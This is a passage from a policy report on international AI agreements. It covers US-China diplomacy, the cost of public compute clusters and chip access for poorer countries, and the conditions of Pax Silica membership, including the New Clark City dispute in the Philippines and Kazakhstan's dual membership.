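The drafts differ widely on withdrawal. Finke would require four months' notice because a state outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to react. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, and the departing state would have to hand over its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Even after leaving, it would face sabotage or attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

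The stricter terms would protect the remaining members better if anyone could enforce them. But the United States holds about three quarters of the world's AI compute, and no other state could make it destroy its chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two powers could address this by installing switches that allow each to shut down the other's clusters. A government would need extraordinary trust in the agreement to accept such switches before joining. Finke assumes that there are no switches and that leaving would mainly damage a state's reputation. This seems closer to what the first version of a treaty would look like.

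An agreement could also fail while every state was still formally a member. If one government suspected another of running a secret project, it might decide that racing openly was safer than continuing to comply. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues propose that a state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and that the other side can request an inspection. These deadlines would be useful even in an agreement that only required states to exchange information.

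### Current diplomacy

The United States and China have taken a few steps that resemble the early stages. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing the dialogue in almost identical terms, as a way to exchange "views on risks and benefits". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was due to meet by November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement.

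Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), a republished report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for closer coordination on AI security and for AI to stay under human control. Trump named AI, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Xinhua account does not mention this.

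The incident channel corresponds to part of the second stage in the plan by Scher and colleagues, and the statements about human control correspond to part of the first, but neither concerns compute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big disputes left unresolved at Shenzhen. The American rule against large-scale Chinese use of foreign data centres took effect on the day the presidents met.

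In the United States, AI companies made voluntary safety commitments in September 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. If Congress made audits compulsory, they could begin the domestic regulation in Belfield's plan. The deadlines Reuters describes do not cover chip sales or the size of training runs.

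Britain wants an international agreement, which it calls the Manchester Compact, from its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
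- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the aims mentions sharing or limiting compute. The plan for independent checks comes closest to the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, but the plan has no compute threshold to determine which developers it covers and no power to stop a project. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, which could fill some of these gaps.

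Britain is also reversing Belfield's order. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government will seek common international safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law. This avoids burdening British companies alone. But Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, is based in London, so if Britain legislated first, it could apply its proposed standards there and show other countries how they work.

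The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes the support of both as essential. Both countries could probably sign a text based on the four aims, as they did when they endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Getting them to agree to a threshold or a duty to disclose data centres would be much harder.

### Would either great power move first?

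Critics can object that neither the United States nor China will stop first, since each would expect the other to use the time to catch up or pull ahead. The plans' own estimates support this objection. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone would gain only six months, and Finke puts the American lead at about seven months.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but argue that leaders who understood the danger would want one, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, including the one that built it. Their stages would let the two governments start with less burdensome measures and adopt more burdensome ones as their concern grew. Each government would also keep its own means of checking the other, so neither would have to rely on an international body.

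The first reply is correct but limited. In the invented restraint agreement, a state lost 10 by limiting its training and gained only 3 in safety from doing so. A government that expected its own largest runs to harm it by more than 10 would stop without a treaty, and would want one mainly to stop the others. But leaders would have to believe this quite firmly. If they put the expected harm at 8, each would still prefer to continue while the other stopped.

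Exchanging information requires little of either country, whereas the ban would stop the most valuable projects of both countries' largest AI companies. The early stages only postpone this problem, but they can reduce one cause of the deadlock, the fear that the other side would cheat in secret. Two governments that had compared records and tested inspections for several years would have better grounds for accepting a limit than two that had only issued declarations.

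Belfield's plan starts with the United States regulating its own companies, so it doesn't need China to move first. Allied rules and control over chips would then put pressure on everyone else. This is a more practical start, but it gives American companies a reason to resist rules that their Chinese rivals do not face. Scholefield and colleagues would require oversight at once but a pause only if the network found an unacceptable risk, so no country would have to give up a project on the day it signed. But the country with the more advanced model would probably face the decision to pause first, and would then have the same reason to refuse.

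Each government could now give the other the location and capacity of its ten largest civilian AI data centres, as a modest test of both sides' intentions. Satellites can already find sites of that size, so neither side would reveal much, and each could check the other's list against its own satellite images. The announcements from Washington in September and Shenzhen in November include no such exchange.

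## Money, electricity and chips: the material obstacles

Most states have few or no large AI data centres, so they could not join an agreement to exchange lists of them. They mainly want a treaty to give them access to computing power. Any state with enough money can try to buy access, but a state that wants a say in how a shared system works usually has to contribute something, such as chips, capital, a site with reliable power or skilled staff. India has a fair amount of all these, while the poorest countries lack nearly all of them.

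### Which countries have AI data centres

The world had about 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented data-centre capacity in 2024, according to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026). The United States had 67% of it, three countries together had 81%, and the ten largest national markets had 93%. All other countries combined had about 1 gigawatt, a fifth of what the UAE plans for its Abu Dhabi campus.

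The widely quoted count of 32 host countries comes from an Oxford-led research group. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins had earlier examined which states could govern AI through the computing power on their territory, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. For their 2025 study, they counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large linked data centres) and found that 132 were equipped for AI. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

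The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* adds that more than 150 countries have virtually no access to the computing power needed for training. This slightly overstates the lack of access, because the study counted the public clouds of major American, Chinese and European providers and could miss local companies and government clusters. A firm in Nairobi can also rent chips in another country over the internet.

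A country can also host a data centre without running it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and identified a domestic operator for only 16% of those meant for AI. The true share may be higher, because nearly half of the AI projects had no identifiable operator.

Middle-income countries differ widely. India has a public scheme with more than 38,000 chips. Brazil has pledged $4 billion for AI, according to TechRepublic's *Global Divide*. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts 19 data centres of all kinds in Kenya, 28 in Nigeria and 64 in South Africa. Indonesia faces a legal obstacle as well as material ones, because most buyers there have needed an American licence for advanced chips since November 2026.

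In low-income countries the difficulties start earlier, because only 27% of people use the internet, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, calculated that moderate monthly use of a leading model through its developer's programming interface cost about 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia and 9% in India. Prices were already falling fast, but many people would still be unable to get online.

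### What 1,000 chips would cost

A public cluster of 1,000 of Nvidia's recent chips would need about 3 megawatts of power. Epoch AI estimates that a large US cloud company spends $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of AI computing equipment, including electricity, staff and a yearly share of the price of the chips and buildings. At that rate, the cluster would cost a government about $25.5 million a year.

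A year has 8,760 hours, so the cluster can supply 8.76 million chip-hours. If users keep it busy 80% of the time, they get 7 million useful hours at about $3.60 each. If they keep it busy 30%, they get 2.6 million hours at $9.70 each, because an idle chip costs almost as much as a busy one.

| Assumption | Cost per year | Cost per useful hour at 80% use | Cost per useful hour at 30% use |
|---|---|---|---|
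| US cloud company's costs | $25.5 million | $3.60 | $9.70 |
| Hardware loan at 15% interest | $30.7 million | $4.40 | $11.70 |
| Hardware replaced after three years | $39 million | $5.60 | $14.80 |
| Donor pays for half of the hardware | $14.7 million | $2.10 | $5.60 |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI modelled a 1-gigawatt site, and chips for a small public cluster would probably cost more each. An earlier version of the model, for a 100-megawatt site with older chips, gave $10.8 million per megawatt. But *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. At that density, 1,000 chips would need only 2.1 megawatts, and each hour would cost about 30% less.

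The government could rent instead. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports a median advertised price of $5.45 an hour for the newest chips in November 2026. At American costs, owning the cluster is cheaper than renting by the hour only if users keep it busy more than about 53% of the time. With the 15% loan, that threshold rises to 64%.

### Capital and borrowing

The government has to spend most of the money before anyone uses a chip. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a leading AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that rate, a 3-megawatt data centre would cost $132 million, including $90 million for hardware.

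In Epoch AI's model, the yearly hardware cost is 24% of the purchase price, the same as the yearly payment on a five-year loan at about 6.5% interest. At 15% interest, a hypothetical rate for a country with weak credit, the yearly payment rises to about 30% of the price, which adds $5.2 million a year to the cost of the cluster.

Concessional loans, which charge less than the market rate, would deal with this. If a development bank lent the $90 million at 2% instead of 15%, the government would save about $7.8 million a year. The loan should run for no longer than the chips stay useful, or the government could still be paying for them when it needs to buy replacements.

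Grants are simpler for the recipient, but the table shows that they may not make up for low use. If a donor pays for half of the hardware and the cluster is busy 30% of the time, an hour still costs $5.60, which is more than on a busy cluster with no grant. Donors should therefore ask for evidence of demand before they pay for machines, and perhaps release the money in stages as use grows.

Existing export finance is small by comparison. Dennis and colleagues report that the Export-Import Bank of the United States, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, authorised nearly $8 million for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023. That would pay for less than a tenth of the hardware in the example.

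### Electricity

Electricity for the cluster would cost about $1.6 million a year at the American price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. This assumes the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, as in Epoch AI's model. Doubling the electricity price would add about 22 cents to the cost of each useful hour at 80% use, much less than expensive borrowing would add.

Reliability matters more, because each hour without power wastes about $2,900 in fixed and running costs, and six-hour daily power cuts would keep use below 75% regardless of demand. Backup generators can reduce the loss but cost money to buy and run. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* calls reliable electricity a major bottleneck and notes that even South Africa, the continent's largest data-centre market, has a history of scheduled blackouts.

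Several neighbouring countries could share a regional centre built wherever the power supply is best, instead of each building a weak one. As in any jointly owned pool, the other countries would want guarantees from the host.

### Small orders in a tight market

A government with the money may still have to wait for chips. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s to rent in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour.

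Providers could choose their customers, and they preferred long contracts with large advance payments. AI companies reserve clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 chips for four or five years, which lets a provider borrow against the guaranteed income. A ministry that wants 1,000 chips and can only commit its budget one year at a time is a much less attractive customer.

Indian companies describe the same problem. In Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), Sheetal Lalwani of the payments company Juspay says suppliers have promised chips in three to six months. The investor Rahul Agarwalla says that a three-year commitment helps a company get capacity, but that start-ups can't easily predict how much they will need.

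Pooled purchasing would let small buyers place orders closer in size to those of large ones. If 24 governments combined orders of 1,000 chips each, the total would match the smallest of the big AI companies' deals. Gavi, an organisation through which donors subsidise vaccines for poorer countries, is a precedent from health. But the governments would have to agree on the same chips and delivery dates, and someone with good credit would have to guarantee the payments. Each country would still need any export licence that applied to it.

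### Connections and skilled staff

A distant data centre is adequate for some uses. A researcher in Senegal can send a training job to Norway and collect the result the next day. A telephone service that translates speech needs an answer almost at once, so delays on long connections matter. The law may also require patients' records to stay in the country. Governments could rent capacity abroad for research and training, and use regional centres for services that have to be fast or local.

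Neither option helps people who are offline. Dennis and colleagues cite figures showing that 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa used the internet in 2023, and a study that found 47% of people online in the region's cities but only 12% in rural areas. Cables, mobile towers and cheap devices would probably help such places more at first than a cluster of advanced chips, and they would stay useful for much longer.

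Staff are scarce because other countries compete for them. Dennis and colleagues report that leading AI companies pay some researchers over $1 million a year, and that in 2022 only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. Running a public cluster takes engineers, rather than researchers of that kind, to keep the machines working and help users adapt their software.

The NZ Herald reports that a lack of computing power is one reason skilled people leave. Training people without supplying machines may therefore prepare them to emigrate, and machines stand idle if nobody is trained to use them. A scheme that paid for training, machines and subsequent jobs would be more likely to succeed than one that supplied only chips. The IAEA's technical cooperation projects, which train staff in member states, are a possible model.

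### Keeping the chips busy: India and Cassava

Demand has been very different for two existing schemes. The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission pays private companies to supply computing time below the market price. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, is building what it calls AI factories in several African countries.

| | IndiaAI Mission | Cassava Technologies |
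|---|---|---|
| Chips available | 38,231 offered by suppliers in March 2026 | More than 2,000 in Cape Town |
| Chips planned | 10,000 more in the latest bidding round | 12,000 at five sites; an ambition of 40,000 by 2030 |
| Users served | 237 approved projects by August 2026 | Unclear |
| Demand | "Not enough uptake", according to an official | Full sooner than expected |

IANS reports that India's approved users pay about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) per chip-hour. Of the first 190 projects, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to start-ups and small companies, and 36 to academics, students and other researchers.

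By August the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,231 chips running together could supply that in about ten days. The chips may not be idle, since suppliers also have commercial customers and may not have installed every chip. The reported hours may also leave out the 20 model-building projects, which the government lists separately. But a senior official quoted in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) said that demand in India was too low.

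The same newspaper reported the shortage at companies like Juspay two weeks later. Both accounts can be true, because Juspay wants its own chips, while the public scheme offers approved applicants hours of computing time. Some of the scheme's chips, such as Intel's Gaudi 2, may also be unsuitable for software written for Nvidia chips.

In response, the government will buy five years of computing time from the winning companies in the latest bidding round and distribute it as people apply. This gives suppliers a steady income, but taxpayers will pay for any hours nobody uses. The government is also likely to encourage suppliers to sell spare time abroad at commercial prices, which would make India a small exporter of computing power. Buyers in Nepal or Kenya could benefit, although the American remote-access rule would limit sales to Chinese companies.

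Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects to the subsidy itself. Computing takes up more than 40% of the mission's budget, chips lose value within a few years, and the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability falls without any help from India. Sahdev would spend more on data in Indian languages. The point about data is a good one, but India could end up paying more if it waits for cheap chips. According to Sarı, the median hourly price of the newest chips more than doubled between October 2024 and November 2026. Turning a language dataset into a useful model also takes computing power.

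Cassava has the opposite problem. It planned to install 12,000 Nvidia chips in five countries at a cost of $720 million, according to *Masiyiwa's Cassava taps Silicon Valley's Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026). *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* (Bannier, 2026) reports that Cape Town has just over 2,000, about a sixth of the plan. Cassava and Vodafone have also launched a project in Egypt (Telecompaper, *Vodafone Business and Cassava Technologies launch Egypt's first national AI factory*), but it is unclear how many chips are working there.

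Money seems to be the main limit on Cassava's growth. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026), the company is seeking up to $1 billion from investors in the Middle East and the United States, mostly for chips. The 40,000 chips would need more than 100 megawatts, but the proposed second South African site has room for only 20 megawatts.

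Cassava's full data centre is weak evidence of broad demand, since a few large customers could use 2,000 chips. Still, its gradual approach suits an uncertain market. A regional scheme could open with a few hundred chips, sign up universities and ministries from several countries, and expand once use passed, say, 60% of capacity. Small later orders could again go to the back of the queue, so the scheme would benefit from an option to buy more chips at a fixed price.

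For the poorest countries, computing credits are a better start than owning a cluster. A credit pays a cloud company only for the hours a user needs, so nobody has to build anything or pay for idle machines. At Sarı's median price, $1 million would buy about 183,000 chip-hours, enough to keep 21 chips running all year. But the country owns nothing when the credits run out, and when chips are scarce the cloud company may have no hours to sell unless the donor has reserved them.

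### Why supplier states might share

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of benefit sharing:

- sharing the resources needed to develop AI, such as computing power, data and trained people;
- sharing access to finished systems, through open models, subsidies or lower prices in poorer countries;
- sharing the money AI earns, through company donations, taxes and aid, or an international fund that owns shares in AI companies.

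Which method of benefit sharing people favour depends on why they support it. Those who want to reduce poverty may prefer money, because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. Those who want countries to control their own technology have more reason to ask for chips and training, since a subsidised subscription leaves the supplier in control of the technology.

Supplier states might agree because they could require recipients to follow safety standards, on the model of Atoms for Peace. They could also win support for their export controls and diplomatic aims, and create customers for their companies. Dennis and colleagues add that some shared technology also protects the supplier, because an AI system that detects a cyberattack or an epidemic abroad may stop it from spreading.

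Sharing might also persuade a country that is behind not to race. If it can count on a portion of the benefits, it has less reason to take risks to build its own advanced systems. This only works if the promise is credible, and wealthy countries have a discouraging record on foreign aid. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income.

The commercial and diplomatic motives are the most convincing, because American and Chinese policy already reflects them. But they would produce uneven access, because a supplier has more to gain from a large market or a useful ally than from a small, poor country. A treaty that relied on suppliers' self-interest would therefore need a separate fund for countries with little to offer.

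### The risks of sharing compute

Dennis and colleagues take seriously the objection that wider access to computing power is dangerous. More people could use it for cyberattacks or to help design biological weapons. Having more developers at the frontier could also increase the pressure to skip safety tests, and giving technology to a country that is behind might improve its chances of winning and so encourage it to race.

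How serious this is depends on how much compute is shared. At the chip speed assumed for Europe's gigafactories, the 1,000-chip cluster would need about 30 years to repeat the training of GPT-6 Astra, so it would add almost nothing to competition at the frontier. But it could pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues in 12 days, and it could run a dangerous model that someone had copied. An access treaty would therefore need some rules on use even for small clusters.

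A recipient of donated computing time is still dependent, since the donor can withdraw that time as easily as any other foreign supplier could. Dennis and colleagues also describe how a supplier could restrict trade, then offer to relax the restrictions in exchange for concessions. The recipient would be making concessions for access it might otherwise have had through the market.

Safeguards against misuse can make a country more dependent on its supplier. Cloud companies can check what kind of work their customers are running and stop it, which reassures the supplier but worries a government that wants control over its own systems. Chips that a country owns are harder to switch off remotely, but also harder to monitor.

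A regional centre could offer a compromise. Its member states would own the chips and employ the staff who check how people use them. The supplier would receive regular reports and could ask for an inspection. Euratom's members got a similar arrangement when they accepted nuclear safeguards in the 1970s.

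## Conditions of membership: the political and legal obstacles

A government that can pay for chips, electricity and staff still has to accept the supplier's conditions. It may have to police its own exports, meet foreign security standards, drop some Chinese equipment and customers, invest in the supplier's economy and let inspectors into its data centres. These conditions now come mostly from bilateral deals and American export rules, since neither Pax Silica nor WAICO promises its members any computing power. An access treaty would probably keep many of them.

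### Export controls and customs checks

Suppliers set strict terms mainly to prevent diversion, in which a buyer passes chips on to someone the supplier would have refused. They have good reason to worry about it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, about seven times what G42's first licence allowed, if each GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s.

To prevent diversion, a country needs a law on re-exports, an office that issues licences, customs officers who can recognise controlled hardware, and courts that punish people who falsify paperwork. If 1,000 chips and the equipment around them cost $90 million, a server with eight chips is worth about $720,000, and it fits in a crate. Officers would have to find that crate among thousands of ordinary computer shipments, and a smuggler could afford large bribes.

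Even a government that adopts such controls may not get easier access. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports and transit of American AI chips in July 2025, but the US rule of November 2026 still put it among the five countries with a high risk of diversion. The rule also listed Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica. Washington may have had evidence that chips were still leaking through both countries, but other governments can't tell from this what they would have to do to stay off the list.

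### Security standards and the example of G42

When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, an accompanying assurance agreement set security and export-control standards for G42. The company could afford to meet these standards and test a monitoring system because it had Emirati state backing, a large American partner to help with the work, and the prospect of enough chips to justify the expense.

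A poorer country would have to spread similar costs over far fewer chips. Suppose security staff, outside audits, monitoring software and legal advice cost $3 million a year, an invented figure. The table compares this with the yearly cost of data centres of different sizes, using Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million per megawatt.

| Data centre | Chips | Yearly cost | Compliance as a share of that cost |
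|---|---|---|---|
| One country's public cluster | 1,000 | $25.5 million | 12% |
| A regional centre | 10,000 | $255 million | 1.2% |
| G42's first licence | 35,000 | $850 million | 0.4% |

For the small cluster, compliance would add 43 cents to each useful chip-hour at 80% use and $1.14 at 30% use. The real gap between small and large sites would be somewhat narrower, because a large site needs more guards and auditors. But the small country would also have to find trained security staff, who are scarce and can earn more abroad.

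A country could avoid most of this work by letting an American cloud company build and run the data centre. American rules encourage this by exempting US companies from many of the licences that local companies need. The country would get computing time quickly, but it would be renting from a company that answers to another government.

### Chinese equipment, partners and customers

G42 also had to loosen its ties with China. Before the Microsoft deal, it sold its holdings in Chinese companies and promised to phase out Chinese hardware. Phasing out that hardware is harder for a country whose mobile networks run on Huawei equipment and whose government has no money to replace it. Even in the United States, small telephone companies needed federal money to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress set aside $1.9 billion and added about $3 billion in December 2024.

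The limit on Chinese customers also affects a small data centre's income. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, would reach the threshold in the American remote-access rule if companies headquartered in China used 30% of the cluster. Its suppliers would then need a licence. Chinese companies are short of chips and keen to rent abroad, so they may be the customers most likely to fill an underused cluster. If the data centre turns them away, taxpayers could end up paying for unused chips.

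### Investment and inspection

Matching investment on the Emirati model would roughly double the capital a buyer needs. For the 1,000-chip cluster, the government would spend $132 million at home and another $132 million on a data centre in the United States. A state without that money can offer land, minerals or cheap power, as the Philippines is doing. These can be harder to give up than cash because people already live on the land or depend on its water.

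Foreign inspectors in a data centre might see company secrets, patients' records or government files, which the host's law may forbid. Inspectors also usually want protection from local courts. IAEA inspectors have immunity for their official acts, which stops a host from arresting them for writing an unwelcome report. Parliaments may accept such immunity for a few named inspectors, but putting a whole industrial zone under foreign law is a much greater demand. Philippine officials say the United States made that demand at New Clark City.

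### The dispute over New Clark City

When the Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026, it and the United States announced a 1,620-hectare industrial hub at New Clark City, on former US military land about 100 kilometres north of Manila. The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 April that the hub would operate under US law and have diplomatic protections.

A month later Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, visited the site with Joshua Bingcang, who then headed the Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), the Philippine state agency developing the land. When reporters asked about the Journal's story, Bingcang replied, "That's their request, but we did not agree to that," according to The Star's *Philippines rejects special US status for planned Luzon industrial hub* (2026).

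Manila Bulletin's *US wants American law to govern new Philippine AI hub* (2026) reports that Helberg indicated one option for the talks was to treat the hub as diplomatic property, much like an embassy. US common law would apply there, and protections would resemble diplomatic immunity. Bingcang said that Philippine agencies had already rejected this as illegal, and that the hub would get "a regular business development contract".

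In a post on X on 25 May, Helberg denied that the United States had sought diplomatic immunity and said that reports had taken his remarks out of context. He wrote that the aim was legal certainty for investors. A State Department spokesperson would not explain why his account differed from what Philippine officials had said.

Bingcang's account is more convincing, because Bingcang spoke for the agency that had received the request and BusinessWorld's *BCDA rejects US jurisdiction claims on AI hub* reports the same refusal. The Star's reporter asked Helberg on the day whether Washington would keep pressing for immunity and US law, and Helberg declined to "get ahead of those conversations". But neither government has published the proposal. The two accounts might partly reflect different meanings of "immunity", since a request to treat the site like an embassy could imply immunity for the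 people working there without mentioning it.

Reports also differ on which Philippine laws will apply. Manila Bulletin names the Investors' Lease Act and the law that created the BCDA, while The Star names the BCDA law and the Special Economic Zone Act. The lease law governs how long foreigners can rent land, and the zone law governs investment incentives, so both could apply. Whichever laws apply, Philippine courts would keep their authority. Pacific Forum's *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the economic anchor of the US Philippine alliance* (2026) describes the hub as having "agreed to operate without extraterritoriality", although the governments had not signed final terms.

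American officials had reason to worry that a deal would not outlast the government that signed it. Philippine presidents serve a single six-year term, and The Next Web's *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines* notes that new governments have overturned their predecessors' investment arrangements. A chip factory takes much longer than six years to pay for itself. Manila Bulletin's 2026 editorial *High price of certainty in New Clark City* called the American demands extreme but accepted that the Philippines had a lot of work to do to attract leading technology companies.

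The Philippines could offer some of that certainty without giving up jurisdiction. A contract could send disputes to international arbitration, fix taxes for a set number of years and require compensation if a later government changed the terms. Investors use such clauses in many countries.

Manila's refusal had support well beyond the left. The country's main business chamber backed it, according to Manila Bulletin's *PCCI backs rejection of US immunity* (2026). The site's past made any special status for Americans especially sensitive. Smith's *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal* (2026) notes that Clark was once a US air base, and that in 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty that would have kept American bases in the country.

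### Land, water and minerals

Keeping Philippine law in force did not satisfy people near the site. Members of the Aeta, an Indigenous people, have sought recognition of their ancestral land there since 1994. Bingcang said that the hub would stand on public land and displace no Indigenous communities. But *Trump’s Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project* (Le, 2026) reports that Aeta residents describe pressure to leave. It also reports that Tech Policy Press has seen a letter from the BCDA telling one resident that the project would affect their land.

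The BCDA expects the finished hub to need 65 to 90 million litres of water a day and up to 3 gigawatts of electricity, three fifths of the power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. It plans to collect and recycle surplus river water, and it has awarded a contract for 500 megawatts of solar power, a sixth of the hub's maximum demand. Cathleen De Guzman, who leads a network of opponents, asked Le why the government could find water and energy for the hub when many Filipino families lack both.

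Minerals are the other main grievance, and critics call the plan "plunder" (Beltran, 2026, *Philippines’ Pax Silica AI hub plan slammed for mineral ‘plunder’*). CEC Philippines' *Pax Silica and the Cost of “Progress”* (2026), a policy brief by opponents of the project, argues that foreign companies would capture much of the value while mining spread into farmland and ancestral land. Trade official Ceferino Rodolfo replied that the country already exports raw nickel and copper, and that the hub would let it process them at home. That could benefit the country, but only if the hub includes processing plants. In August, Newsbytes.PH's *Pax Silica plans still unclear as BCDA admits lack of local consultation* (2026) reported that foreign investors had yet to submit a development plan.

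The Philippine government hopes for up to $70 billion in investment and 130,000 to 200,000 jobs, depending on the official estimate. *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub* (Seth, 2026) reports that President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. promised "quality jobs" in his annual address in July. Computing power is a much smaller part of the offer. The trade department said in August that the hub would focus on advanced manufacturing rather than AI data centres. The Philippines could therefore supply land, water and two rent-free years without getting much compute in return.

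Thousands protested before Trump's visit to Manila in November, and Human Rights Watch documented at least 245 arrests. Trump left without a signed agreement on the hub. Opponents have asked the government to publish the draft, which Smith calls a reasonable place to start because people need to read the text to comment usefully on it.

On 1 December, Helberg said the Philippines would decide what to build on the site (Uy, 2026, *Philippines to get final say on Pax Silica projects*). *「矽和平」項目 最終決定權在菲* (2026), from a Chinese-language newspaper in Manila, adds that the two sides had not agreed on any terms, although the Philippine Board of Investments still expected to sign by the end of the year. The BCDA has promised not to move any community until it has respected residents' rights and secured the money. Its proposed 2027 budget has no line item for the site, so compensation would have to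 come from the agency's corporate funds and private investors.

In May, Helberg had expected a deal "sooner rather than later", according to Interaksyon's *US, Philippines to reach deal on economic security zone* (2026), and the governments had given themselves two years. Manila's experience so far suggests that a buyer can refuse a condition without being expelled. It is not yet clear what Manila will lose by refusing, because no company has publicly committed to the site.

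### Kazakhstan's two memberships

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. It is the only state confirmed to have signed both.

So far it has gained mostly opportunities. Pax Silica gives it a way to attract investment in minerals, data centres and manufacturing, and The Times of Central Asia describes the country as a potentially important link in the AI supply chain. In WAICO it has a vote equal to China's. It signed both agreements without being promised a specific number of chips.

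Double membership also gives a country an alternative if either side restricts access to its technology. The United States can restrict chips, and The Times of Central Asia reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models.

Neither group's founding text seems to forbid joining both, and China evidently did not mind that Kazakhstan had joined the American group first. But in August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the June statement on AI. *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (Reuters, 2026) says that countries would face exclusion from the US-led coalition if they also joined China's.

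The draft may be narrower than that. According to bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances*, the draft rules out competing initiatives whose requirements conflict with those of Pax Silica. WAICO requires so little of its members that a conflict is hard to find. They can still buy American chips and enforce American export conditions. A US official took a harder line, telling Reuters that partners "can't have it both ways".

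The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* reports that the letter was undated and that Reuters could not find out when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change. RFE/RL (2026) wrote in September that Kazakhstan was reportedly under pressure to choose. Kazakhstan was still listed as a Pax Silica member in November. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) says the country's double membership "could now become consequential".

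In the draft, the State Department calls a signature "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", which is odd because the Declaration imposes no legal duties. A letter could not turn the Declaration into a treaty, but Washington can enforce the new condition without one by refusing export licences and investment. States that signed because nothing was required of them may find that more is now expected. TechCentral, which carried the Reuters report, says the United States hopes to "starve China of resources" in the race to build the most advanced AI.

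### European and Dutch concerns about autonomy

Rich countries worry about similar pressure. Before the European Union joined Pax Silica in June 2026, critics argued that membership could weaken the EU's control over its export rules and semiconductor policy. Supporters thought more secure supply chains were worth the risk. In the Netherlands, officials and companies feared that further limits on sales to China would hurt ASML, which makes machines for producing chips.

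Both joined anyway, and the Declaration did not change their export rules. The Dutch could also wait six months before signing, because no other country has a company like ASML. The Philippines has nickel and a large site, but other countries have those too.

The EU also imposes its own conditions, such as the security veto over outsiders' access to its planned gigafactories. European governments therefore don't object to security conditions as such, but they want to write the terms themselves. The Philippine and Kazakh governments want the same but have less power to insist on it.

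### Making the conditions easier to meet

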